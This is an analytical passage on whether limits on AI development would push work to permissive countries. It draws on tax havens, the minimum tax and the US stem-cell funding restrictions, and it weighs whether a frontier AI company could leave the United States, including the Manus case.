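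The United States had already used its financial power to get similar data for itself. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 law, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by their American customers. A bank that refuses can lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Few international banks could afford that, so banks cooperated even in countries long known for secrecy. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a common standard for exchanging account data automatically. More than a hundred jurisdictions adopted it, including Switzerland and Singapore, but the United States did not.

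FATCA did not need every haven's government to agree in advance, because it pressured banks that needed American business. A comparable rule for AI would have to put pressure on foreign developers through something they cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips or American customers. Dangerous AI development is also harder to define than bank secrecy, because a bank either reports an account or does not, while a developer can run all the required tests badly.

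The global minimum tax gives havens a reason to raise their tax rates. It aims to make large multinationals pay at least 15 percent in every country where they operate. More than 130 countries agreed to it in 2021, and by January 2026 more than 65 had begun to implement it, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). Suppose a company books $100 million of profit in a haven that charges 5 percent. The haven collects $5 million, and the company's home country can collect the missing $10 million. If the home country doesn't, other participating countries where the company operates may be able to. If the haven raises its rate to 15 percent, it can keep the whole $15 million, and the company's total tax stays the same.

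The minimum tax weakens the last haven's position. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, a haven that holds out gains customers as its competitors close. Under the minimum tax, other countries cancel most of the tax saving it offers, so a haven that holds out mainly gives up revenue. Early results are consistent with this. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in revenue. Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the newspaper that fewer than one in ten multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax.

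Parkinson has an interest in presenting the reform as a success, and some companies may be waiting to see how the rules work. Revenue in havens is also a poor measure of whether the reform is working, because a haven could collect more tax from the same shifted profits without returning any to the countries where companies earned them. Speck also quotes Andrew Leahey of Drexel University, who would judge the reform by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits.

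The United States then obtained an exemption for its own companies. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes how the Trump administration demanded the exemption in early 2025, while leading Republicans in Congress threatened to retaliate against foreign companies. In January 2026 more than 145 countries agreed. Other governments can no longer use the minimum tax to top up what an American multinational pays at home or in a third country. They can still charge 15 percent on the profits the company books within their borders.

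Any country whose own tax system meets certain conditions can in principle qualify for the exemption, but so far only the United States has. Manal Corwin, the OECD official who led the work, defended the deal as a way to keep the United States committed to minimum rates, according to The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026). Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, also prefer the deal to the collapse of the scheme.

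In the example above, if the company were American and the haven kept its 5 percent rate, no other participant could collect the missing $10 million under the scheme, though the United States might tax part of the profit under its own rules. The haven could still raise its rate and collect the money itself, but a low rate would again give it something to offer American companies. The United States had used its power to make FATCA work abroad, then used it to weaken a shared rule that many other governments had already started to apply. An AI agreement that depended on the United States or China for enforcement could be weakened in the same way if that country changed its mind.

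### Competition over AI rules

A government that restricts AI must also expect companies and other governments to react. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse these reactions as moves in a game. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. A company then complies or evades, and the government either tolerates the evasion or enforces its rules more strictly, if necessary by applying them abroad. The company can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than accept its censorship laws.

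A company is more likely to comply with a rule if evading it costs more than complying, or if it expects stricter rules after being caught. A government may tolerate evasion because it lacks technical staff or needs another country's help to investigate. The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres is an example of stricter enforcement abroad. If the United States capped AI training at home, a company could similarly try to train through a foreign subsidiary, and Washington would have to decide whether to pursue it there.

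Governments also compete internationally for investment, and companies can play them off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes. Countries might keep different rules and accept some arbitrage, or they might agree on common rules. Companies might apply one large market's strict standard everywhere because separate products cost too much. Or governments might insist on national systems so different that companies have to build separate products or leave some markets.

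*AI regulation* (2025) predicts "strategic fragmentation", in which governments keep control of what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where common rules bring clear economic benefits. It describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that lets foreign products in freely makes it easier for companies to avoid its rules by moving, while one that enforces its own rules on everyone loses some of the advantages of a shared market. Clubs of countries with similar interests can soften this trade-off, but a club that excluded the main havens would do little about leakage.

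Lancieri and colleagues made this prediction while the Trump administration was loosening AI rules, and they suggested that companies might move to the United States to take advantage. If the United States tightened its rules, the same reasoning suggests they might move to the Gulf or Singapore. The analysis does not show how many would go, because it identifies the relevant costs but does not measure them. The worst danger they see is that companies persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules. No company would then need to move, so leakage would be zero, but the rules would achieve almost nothing.

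### Data centres cannot move on paper

Foreign companies can book $8 of profit in Ireland for every dollar of wages there because profits can move without the people who produce them. Training a frontier model requires a data center full of advanced chips, a lot of electricity, and skilled engineers. A government can lower a tax rate in one budget, but it cannot create any of these by changing a law. Much less frontier training should therefore move to permissive countries at first than the shifting of profits to tax havens would suggest, and more should move as those countries build the capacity for it.

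Large data centres are also easier to find than shifted profits. Tørsløv and colleagues found that Orbis, a database of company accounts that many earlier researchers had used, could be used to locate only 17 percent of the profits that multinationals booked worldwide in 2012. Outsiders can see the power lines and cooling that a site on the scale of Stargate UAE needs, but they cannot tell from them whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

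Parts of an AI company can move much as profits do. A company could register in Singapore and transfer ownership of its model weights there while most of its researchers stayed in California. Companies might quickly escape a restriction that applied only to those registered in the United States, with almost no change in where the work happened. If the restriction covered any training run on American soil or by people working there, a company would have to move its chips and staff as well to escape it.

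Governments can also compete for staff and physical assets. The 2026 minimum-tax package protects certain tax incentives, up to 5.5 percent of a company's payroll costs or of the depreciation of its tangible assets in the country, whichever is greater. Data centres lose value quickly as their chips age, so they could qualify for large allowances. A permissive country could use tax breaks to attract the real activity that an AI haven needs, even within a system meant to discourage companies from shifting profits on paper.

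Unlike a tax haven, which gains from other countries' losses, an AI haven could suffer from an accident in its own data centres or from a catastrophe that crosses borders. It therefore has a reason to accept some safety rules without payment or threats. That reason may be weak, though, because the haven would receive most of the investment and bear only part of the global risk.

A slow agreement could do more harm in AI than it did in tax. The OECD published its report on harmful tax competition in 1998 and its standard for automatic exchange of financial account information in 2014, and money that moved from Switzerland to Singapore in between could still be taxed later. If a developer in a permissive country released a dangerous model during a similar delay, a later agreement could not recall the copies.

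## What happened when the United States restricted stem-cell research?

Research, unlike company profits, moves only if somebody does the work elsewhere. From 2001 to 2009 the US government limited its funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, while Britain, Singapore and several other countries welcomed the field. A few well-known scientists left the United States, and researchers later measured how much work the country lost.

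### What the 2001 policy limited

An embryonic stem cell comes from a human embryo about a week old and can develop into almost any tissue in the body. Scientists hoped to use these cells to replace tissue that patients had lost to diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes. Scientists start a stem-cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, by removing cells from an embryo, which destroys it. People who regard an embryo as a human life object to this method.

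Congress had barred federal spending on research that destroys embryos since the mid-1990s, so James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, to isolate human embryonic stem cells for the first time in 1998. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of basic biomedical research at American universities, decided it could still pay for work on cells others had derived with private money. It invited grant applications in August 2000. George W. Bush became president before NIH had awarded any grants, and his administration put the applications on hold.

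On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), federal money could pay for research on existing stem-cell lines if they came from surplus fertility-clinic embryos whose donors had consented without payment. It could not pay for deriving new lines or studying them, for creating embryos for research, or for cloning human embryos. Scientists could still do all of this with private or state money, unless their own state forbade it.

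When Bush vetoed a bill in 2006 that would have loosened the restrictions, the White House insisted that there was no ban and that he was the first president to fund the field, with more than $90 million so far. He was the first under whom grants were actually paid, but his policy was stricter than the rules of 2000. Those rules would also have allowed funding for research on new lines derived with private money, as Levine (2006) explains in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*.

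The policy was also stricter than Bush had suggested. He had counted more than 60 existing stem-cell lines, but only 21 were available five years later, and scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. Laboratories that wanted newer lines generally could not use buildings or equipment that NIH had paid for. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem-cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco, told Capitol Weekly that accounting for every shared expense would have been "a nightmare", so the institute raised private money for separate facilities (*Study sees stem-cell gold rush*).

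### Who left

Critics of the policy often cited Roger Pedersen, who left the same university for Cambridge in September 2001, but he had decided to go before Bush's announcement. Uncertainty about future rules had been enough to make him look abroad. Vaughan (2012) reports that NIH telephoned him early in 2001 to say that it was ending his grant application. His remaining money depended on Geron, and he feared that the company would lose interest. Cambridge offered him a professorship, and the British parliament had recently voted to allow embryo research on serious diseases. Hosting him was cheap. *Stem-cell exile raises hopes*, in Times Higher Education, reports that he was putting together his new team with £1 million from the Medical Research Council, a British public funder.

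Pedersen then helped found what became Cambridge's Stem Cell Institute, which recruited other leading scientists. Counting emigrants can therefore understate the effect of a single departure. Other famous departures are weaker evidence of the policy's effect. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins left the US National Cancer Institute for Singapore, and *Science in Singapore* reports that they blamed politics and budget cuts. But they were cancer researchers, so limits on embryonic stem cells can explain only part of their decision.

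To find out how typical such cases were, Levine surveyed American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and biomedical scientists in less contentious fields a few months later. He received 365 usable replies from the first group and 1,029 from the second. Among heads of laboratories, 34 percent of the stem-cell scientists expected to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his finding that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times more likely than their counterparts to have received any job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times more likely to have received one from abroad.

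These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. Levine warned that there were too few international offers to draw firm conclusions, according to BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?*, and many people turn offers down. Only about a third of the stem-cell scientists he contacted replied, and those who were thinking of moving may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, the survey covered only people still working in the United States, so it missed those who had already emigrated.

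Levine also asked scientists which of eight factors that a state government might influence would matter most in a decision to move. Nearly 37 percent of laboratory heads chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new institution, and 15 percent chose state funding for stem-cell research. A permissive law would thus have done little to attract scientists to a place that didn't already have good ones.

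### How much research the country lost

Publications are a better guide to the totals. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, purely American teams published significantly less than teams elsewhere. But the controversy had not scared American scientists away. Their papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and new American institutions were entering the field about as readily as foreign ones. Of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004, 21 were American.

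In the same paper, 46 percent of the institutions involved were American, but the White House cited it as evidence that American institutions had done 46 percent of all the studies. The paper could not show that the policy caused the gap, because the United States might have lost ground in any new science as other countries invested more.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) dealt with this by comparing stem-cell research with another field. It took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and 51 on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but no policy restricted the second. The study then counted the later American and foreign papers that cited each group. If American work grew more slowly than foreign work in both fields, that would suggest a general shift in world science, but if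 it lagged only in stem cells, the policy would be the likelier cause.

Measured this way, American follow-on research was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the shortfall was no longer statistically detectable, though it may not have vanished. The August 2001 policy cannot explain most of that year's drop, because research in this field took six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which fits Pedersen's story.

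The recovery came mostly from scientists with money or foreign partners. Researchers at the top 25 American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while those at other American institutions had not by 2007. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no effect of the restrictions after that. Some of the restricted work could therefore move abroad without American scientists emigrating.

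More reassuringly, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, by Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), concludes that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It compares the locations of the scientists who wrote 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with those of scientists in two unrestricted fields. A paper with authors in several countries counts for each country.

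| Share of the world's papers | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| United Kingdom (flexible) | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| South Korea (flexible) | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Singapore (flexible) | 4% | 1% | 1% |

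The two results can be reconciled because Vakili and colleagues' totals mostly describe the years after the recovery had begun. Only 42 of their 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years, so a severe drop in 2002 would barely affect the totals. The policy probably delayed American research by a few years without shrinking it permanently. The country's lead did narrow later. *The race is on* finds that foreign laboratories increased their output faster between 2008 and 2010, but by then the field was growing in many countries, and President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

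The totals also understate the effect on the work that the policy targeted. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) separated papers on deriving new stem-cell lines from papers on how the cells develop into tissues. The American share of derivation work fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, while its share of work on development rose from 25 to 32 percent. Only 94 of the 993 papers concerned derivation, so a few papers could change the derivation shares considerably. The American share of derivation work was 24 percent for the whole period up to 2008, which implies that it recovered after 2005.

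Stricter laws seem to have had a much bigger effect. The countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as having tight rules, including Germany, Italy and Japan, typically banned this research instead of just declining to fund it. These countries produced a quarter of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 percent of those on embryonic stem cells. Public attitudes in some of them might have discouraged the work even without a law, and sorting countries into two groups took some judgement. Still, the contrast with the United States is large, and it suggests that American scientists coped because most of what they wanted to do remained legal.

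### California's way around the policy

In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71 by 59 to 41 percent. It committed the state to spend about $300 million a year on stem-cell research for ten years, far more than NIH was spending on human embryonic stem cells. Vaughan describes the fear of losing more scientists like Pedersen as a driving force behind the measure. The federal restriction had led the country's most populous state to become a permissive host for the research.

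Lawsuits held up the money, and the state's new institute made its first grants, worth $12.1 million, only in April 2006. Yet California already accounted for 34 percent of the job offers that stem-cell scientists reported to Levine in 2005, compared with 11 percent of offers in other biomedical fields. Employers and scientists may have acted because they expected the money. California also had advantages that did not come from the vote, including private donors such as Ray Dolby, the founder of Dolby Laboratories, who gave $16 million to the institute in San Francisco. State senator Deborah Ortiz, who wrote a 2002 law that explicitly legalised the research in California, pointed out that leading scientists had been moving there for years.

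The measure cannot have started the national recovery either, because Furman and colleagues date that to 2004, but it probably helped sustain the recovery. Vakili and colleagues found that output in states with and without their own funding followed similar trends until about 2007. Output then rose quickly in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California ended up with 30 percent of American papers in the field. Some of this difference may have arisen because the states that chose to fund the research were already stronger in it.

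When a scientist moved from Michigan to California, the United States lost nothing. Levine told Capitol Weekly that California had helped to prevent emigration, and that most scientists would rather stay in the United States if they had the choice. But according to California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers*, Copeland and Jenkins, who had been considering Stanford, chose Singapore while legal challenges were blocking the Proposition 71 money from which Stanford stood to benefit.

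### Britain, Singapore and South Korea

Britain, Singapore and South Korea all published a larger share of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells than of papers in the comparison fields. All three had rules for the research. In Britain, a scientist who wanted to use human embryos needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which had operated since 1991. Working without one was a crime, and even licensed scientists could not keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days. Pedersen watched part of the parliamentary debate on extending the law to stem-cell research, and its quality impressed him. Britain could offer him public money and a settled decision about what was legal.

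Singapore paired investment with new rules. The government built Biopolis, a complex that houses research institutes beside drug companies, and in 2001 put $17 million into a company called ES Cell International, which owned six of the 21 stem-cell lines that qualified for American federal funding. Bush's policy therefore gave the company a protected place in the American market. A national bioethics committee consulted the public and in 2002 recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old and cloning for research under licence, but banning the cloning of babies. *Public discourses of stem cell science in Singapore (1997–2010)* (2012) describes how the government accepted the advice and passed the cloning ban in 2004. Newspapers and officials were by then presenting the country as a regulatory haven.

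Singapore found it harder to keep its star scientists. It had recruited Alan Colman, who helped to clone Dolly the sheep, to ES Cell International. The company later gave up developing treatments because, Colman said, investors did not want to wait so long for profits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The Scientist's *Singapore loses star stem cell scientist* reports that he then accepted a post at King's College London, becoming the third leading stem-cell scientist to leave Singapore in six months. Copeland and Jenkins resigned after the government decided to reserve 30 percent of its research agency's budget for projects with an industrial partner. Singapore still built lasting capacity. Its biomedical research workforce, most of whom did not work with embryos, grew from 2,150 in 2002 to more than 5,400 in 2011, according to BioSpace's *Singapore's Biopolis*.

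In 2004 Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University in South Korea announced that he had made a stem-cell line from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that he had made lines matched to individual patients. The government funded him generously and treated him as a national hero. But he had fabricated the results. He had also used eggs from junior researchers in his laboratory and from paid donors, and had denied it. Korean journalists and young scientists exposed him in late 2005, and the journal *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006. Before the fraud was exposed, Moon and Cho recall, his announcement had caused a stir among American scientists about how restrictive their own policy was, so a false report of progress abroad strengthened the case for loosening rules in the United States.

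All three countries allowed cloning for research and banned the cloning of babies, so the strictness of the written rules does not explain why the scandal happened in South Korea. But South Korea's bioethics law took effect only in January 2005, almost a year after Hwang's first paper, and the government that had to enforce it had tied its reputation to his success. Britain's licensing authority was older than the field and had nothing to gain from any one scientist's results. It would have been well placed to notice pressure on egg donors, but it too could have missed fabricated data, because a licence to use embryos does not certify that the results are genuine.

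Singapore was more like South Korea than its reputation suggests, because its government both invested in the companies and wrote the rules. After Hwang's fraud was exposed, Singapore mainly responded by assuring people that its regulations and foreign scientific advisers made a similar case unlikely. The advisers may well have helped Singapore avoid one, but with only three countries to compare, luck is also a possible explanation.

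### Editing embryos

Changing the genes of an embryo that will become a baby is far more widely forbidden than stem-cell research, because the child's descendants can inherit the changes. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited this, but they carried no serious penalty. After an international outcry, a Shenzhen court sentenced him in 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The scandal led China to tighten its weak rules without a treaty. It made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, and national ethics guidelines in 2024 again ruled out any clinical use.

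Even so, the search for a permissive country continued. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would produce edited babies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had looked at other countries where it might do the work, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it first wanted to establish whether the technique could be safe. This was only a search for a site, and the report does not show that the Emirati government had agreed to anything.

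National research totals would be a poor measure of whether restrictions on embryo editing succeed. Rebuilding American stem-cell research took hundreds of scientists several years, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team and a few willing couples. If every country but one enforced a ban, patients could still fly to a clinic in that country. Embryo editing therefore resembles the case where AI risk depends on the least careful developer, because stopping nearly everyone may leave most of the danger in place.

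### How far the comparison with AI goes

The most important difference is that Bush restricted only federal funding, while a cap on AI training would also bind private companies. Those companies already pay for nearly all frontier models, so a funding limit like the one in 2001 would hardly affect them. Private donations like Harvard's and state funding like Proposition 71's could not get around a binding federal cap, since a state cannot permit what a valid federal law forbids. Prohibited work would have to move abroad or stop, rather than move to California. The countries that outlawed research on embryonic stem cells are a closer parallel, and they lost much more of that research than the United States did.

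Bush's policy also had a different aim, which was to keep federal money from encouraging the destruction of embryos. It could achieve that even if every affected scientist moved abroad, whereas a cap meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would fail if the dangerous work continued in another country.

Stem-cell laboratories were also cheap to move. A professor with a small team could start again on £1 million, which would cover little of the cost of a data centre for frontier training. But AI research that needs little computing power is as easy to move as Pedersen's laboratory was. A company could also pay foreign partners to do it while its own staff stayed in California, if the rules allowed that.

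American scientists also did less work deriving embryonic stem-cell lines, which federal money could not support, and more research on how existing cells develop. Developers who faced a cap on training runs might similarly put more effort into improving the models they already had or getting more ability from the same amount of computing. This could defeat the purpose of the cap, because a model that becomes dangerous through later improvements is no safer than one that was dangerous when its training ended.

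A new technique eventually eased the conflict over embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 his and other teams did the same with human cells. These induced stem cells can be made from a patient's skin, and they let scientists pursue many of the same treatments without destroying embryos, which was what opponents objected to. They did not replace embryonic cells at once. Stanford Medicine's *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS* (2011) describes laboratories that worked on both kinds, so losing money for one would have harmed work on the other. AI has only partial substitutes of this kind. A specialised model that designs proteins could do some of the medical work of a general one, but it would be no use to a company that sells coding agents.

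## Could a leading AI company move to a permissive country?

A stem-cell scientist could start again abroad with a small team and £1 million, but a company that trains frontier AI models would have to move far more, and the US government could legally block most of it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concludes that such a company would probably fail to leave even if it badly wanted to. The essay considers restrictive federal rules against catastrophic risks as one possible motive for leaving, so its argument applies directly to a United States that tightly limits AI.

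In the essay, a company counts as gone only when the US government has no leverage over it. A company that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept renting American data centres would not qualify, because the US government could still cut off its computing power. To become independent, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. Avoiding a single rule might take much less. If a cap applied only to training runs in the US, the company could stay American and train in Norway. It would have to leave altogether only if the cap also applied to American companies' training runs abroad.

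### Chips

American export controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations. A company that ships its own chips to another country is exporting them, even if it doesn't sell them. The president can tighten the regulations without asking Congress, and violators can go to prison. The regulations are probably the government's strongest power over a departing company. Officials have already used them to cut off the Chinese company Huawei, and a data centre full of chips is hard to hide.

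The essay argues that smuggling is nearly impossible on the necessary scale, because smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier company would need millions. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, make this a little less certain. They suggest that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. Smugglers have therefore moved enough chips to supply a major AI company, but they did so over several years and without the attention a famous company would attract.

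Most frontier developers could not ship their chips abroad because they do not own them, according to Epoch AI. They would have to rent chips in another country, and the choice is limited. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. A May 2025 estimate put China's share at 15 percent, but it used a different method, so China's share has not necessarily fallen.

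Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips.

In theory, 18 percent would be enough for one laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's stock, which puts the whole stock at about 22 million. Eighteen percent of that is about 4 million, or six times what xAI had. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different data. The chips are also scattered across many countries, and other customers already use them. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, so each year a leading laboratory would need a larger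 share of the computing power available abroad.

A company that moved would also have to keep buying new chips. Chip makers depend on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to withhold these from any manufacturer that supplied the company. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If China restricted AI too, it might not let Huawei sell to a company trying to escape similar limits.

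### Money, model weights and staff

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers much more than chips. It lets the government freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest if the president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A relocating company would need a foreign landlord, a foreign bank and probably foreign investors, so almost every step of the move would involve such a transaction.

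A freeze would cut the company off from its American bank accounts and investors. Large banks elsewhere would probably refuse it as a customer, because they need access to the United States, which is also why FATCA worked against bank secrecy. The company might then be unable to pay its staff.

This power is less certain to survive a court challenge than the controls on chips. Judges recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which relied on the same act, though the essay points out that tariffs are taxes, unlike a ban on a transaction. The act also requires a threat from abroad. Because this one would begin with an American company's decision, the government would have to argue that the danger lay in foreign control of the technology. The government might eventually lose, but a company whose accounts were frozen for a year during the case could fall behind other leading AI companies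 even if it won.

Model weights are the easiest of an AI company's assets to move and the hardest to stop at a border, so the essay relies on deterrence. If a highly capable model appeared abroad without a long training run, investigators would suspect that someone had taken the weights, and they could arrest the company's leaders. This threat is weaker if the leaders already live in a country that refuses to extradite them. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened the government's position by showing that officials were willing to treat an AI model as a controlled export. But it was a single, brief order, and it is still unclear how far courts would let the government use this power.

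None of these powers prevents a researcher from resigning and taking a job abroad. The essay concedes this, but doubts that researchers could compete with their former laboratories using only what they remember. The histories of two companies suggest that know-how matters more than the essay implies, but only in combination with chips and money. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and reached the frontier with American investment and American data centres. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral AI in France, where it has not yet trained a model at California's compute threshold. The two companies also differ in strategy and timing, so access to capital and chips may explain only part of the gap between them.

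The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. The fall in arrivals doesn't show that researchers are leaving, but it means that more of the people a foreign laboratory would want to hire are outside the country, where American exit controls don't reach them.

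### Would Washington use these powers?

According to the essay, a frontier company's departure would probably cause so much alarm that any president would act. In July 2025 the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration had also opposed letting chip production move abroad. The essay also argues that moving to a friendly country probably wouldn't help much, because the United States has threatened some allies before to make them enforce chip controls against China. A company might therefore be no safer in London or Ottawa than in Abu Dhabi.

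The American government allows sales of advanced chips to China, its main rival, so it might also let an American AI company move to an ally. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule that followed could permit exports of up to one million chips. The essay argues that chip sales bring the United States profits, jobs and tax revenue, whereas it would gain almost nothing from losing a laboratory. The government can also stop the sales later, but it could hardly force a company to come back.

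Washington's November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres supports this reply, because it tightened control again within a year. The sales still weaken the argument in one respect, because chips already abroad stay there and a company that left later might be able to rent them.

A company could also leave gradually, by putting each new data centre abroad and letting its American ones age until the location of today's chips hardly mattered. OpenAI is already due to be the main tenant of Stargate UAE, and capacity elsewhere is growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI data centres will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, if companies and governments build most of what they have announced.

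The essay answers that the American government would notice a slow departure too, and that the company would still depend on American banks and cloud providers. This is less convincing than its case against a sudden exit, because no single foreign data centre would look like an emergency, and the government has since dropped a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But American chip controls can still apply to chips that are already abroad. A company that built overseas could avoid a limit on training in the United States years before it could get out of the American government's reach.

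The political argument also depends on the government wanting to protect its lead in AI. A government that capped AI for safety would have put safety ahead of that lead, but it would still have a reason to stop companies from leaving, because dangerous work that continued abroad would defeat the purpose of the cap. Officials who cared mainly about the lead would also want the companies to stay.

The government would be less determined to stop a move if the restrictions had other causes. Voters who oppose data centres because of noise or electricity prices might be glad to see them move abroad. The government's leverage could also shrink if a cap lasted long enough for foreign companies to catch up, since fewer customers would then need American technology. Huawei's small output suggests that catching up in chips would take many years.

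If the essay is right, AI companies are bluffing when they threaten to leave, and the United States could restrict them without losing them. Legislators could still weaken the rules if they believed the threat.

### How China reversed the sale of Manus

China has already used its power over a company that had moved abroad. Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users, in March 2025. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By the end of the year it reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, growing at 20 percent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta bought it in late December for about $2 billion.

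China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, opened a security review of Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. The authorities have barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the commission ordered the parties to reverse the sale, four months after Meta had completed it. Manus was by then based in Singapore, but its engineers had built the product in Beijing and Wuhan, which gave regulators a basis for claiming authority over the deal, as IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains.

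Meta complied. In June it cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems, and early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reports that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operations.

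The order reversed Manus's sale to an American company but not its move to Singapore half a year earlier. Beijing might have tolerated Manus as an independent company there indefinitely. Beijing's most personal form of pressure was to keep the founders in China, whereas the American powers described in the Redwood essay work mainly through chips and money. The case is a limited guide to what would happen to a frontier laboratory, because Manus sold an agent and didn't need huge data centres to train a frontier model. A government that went this far over a $2 billion start-up would probably fight harder to keep one of its leading laboratories.

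Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that founders now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some might therefore start their companies elsewhere, in which case a strict rule against leaving would keep existing companies at home but reduce the number of new ones founded there.

### Argentina's offer

Argentina was inviting AI companies to the country while Beijing was forcing the parties to undo the Manus deal. On 4 June 2026, President Javier Milei promised in the Financial Times to keep AI "unregulated" and to offer AI companies the most attractive legal and tax environment, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). Six days earlier, his government had sent Congress a bill to reform company law.

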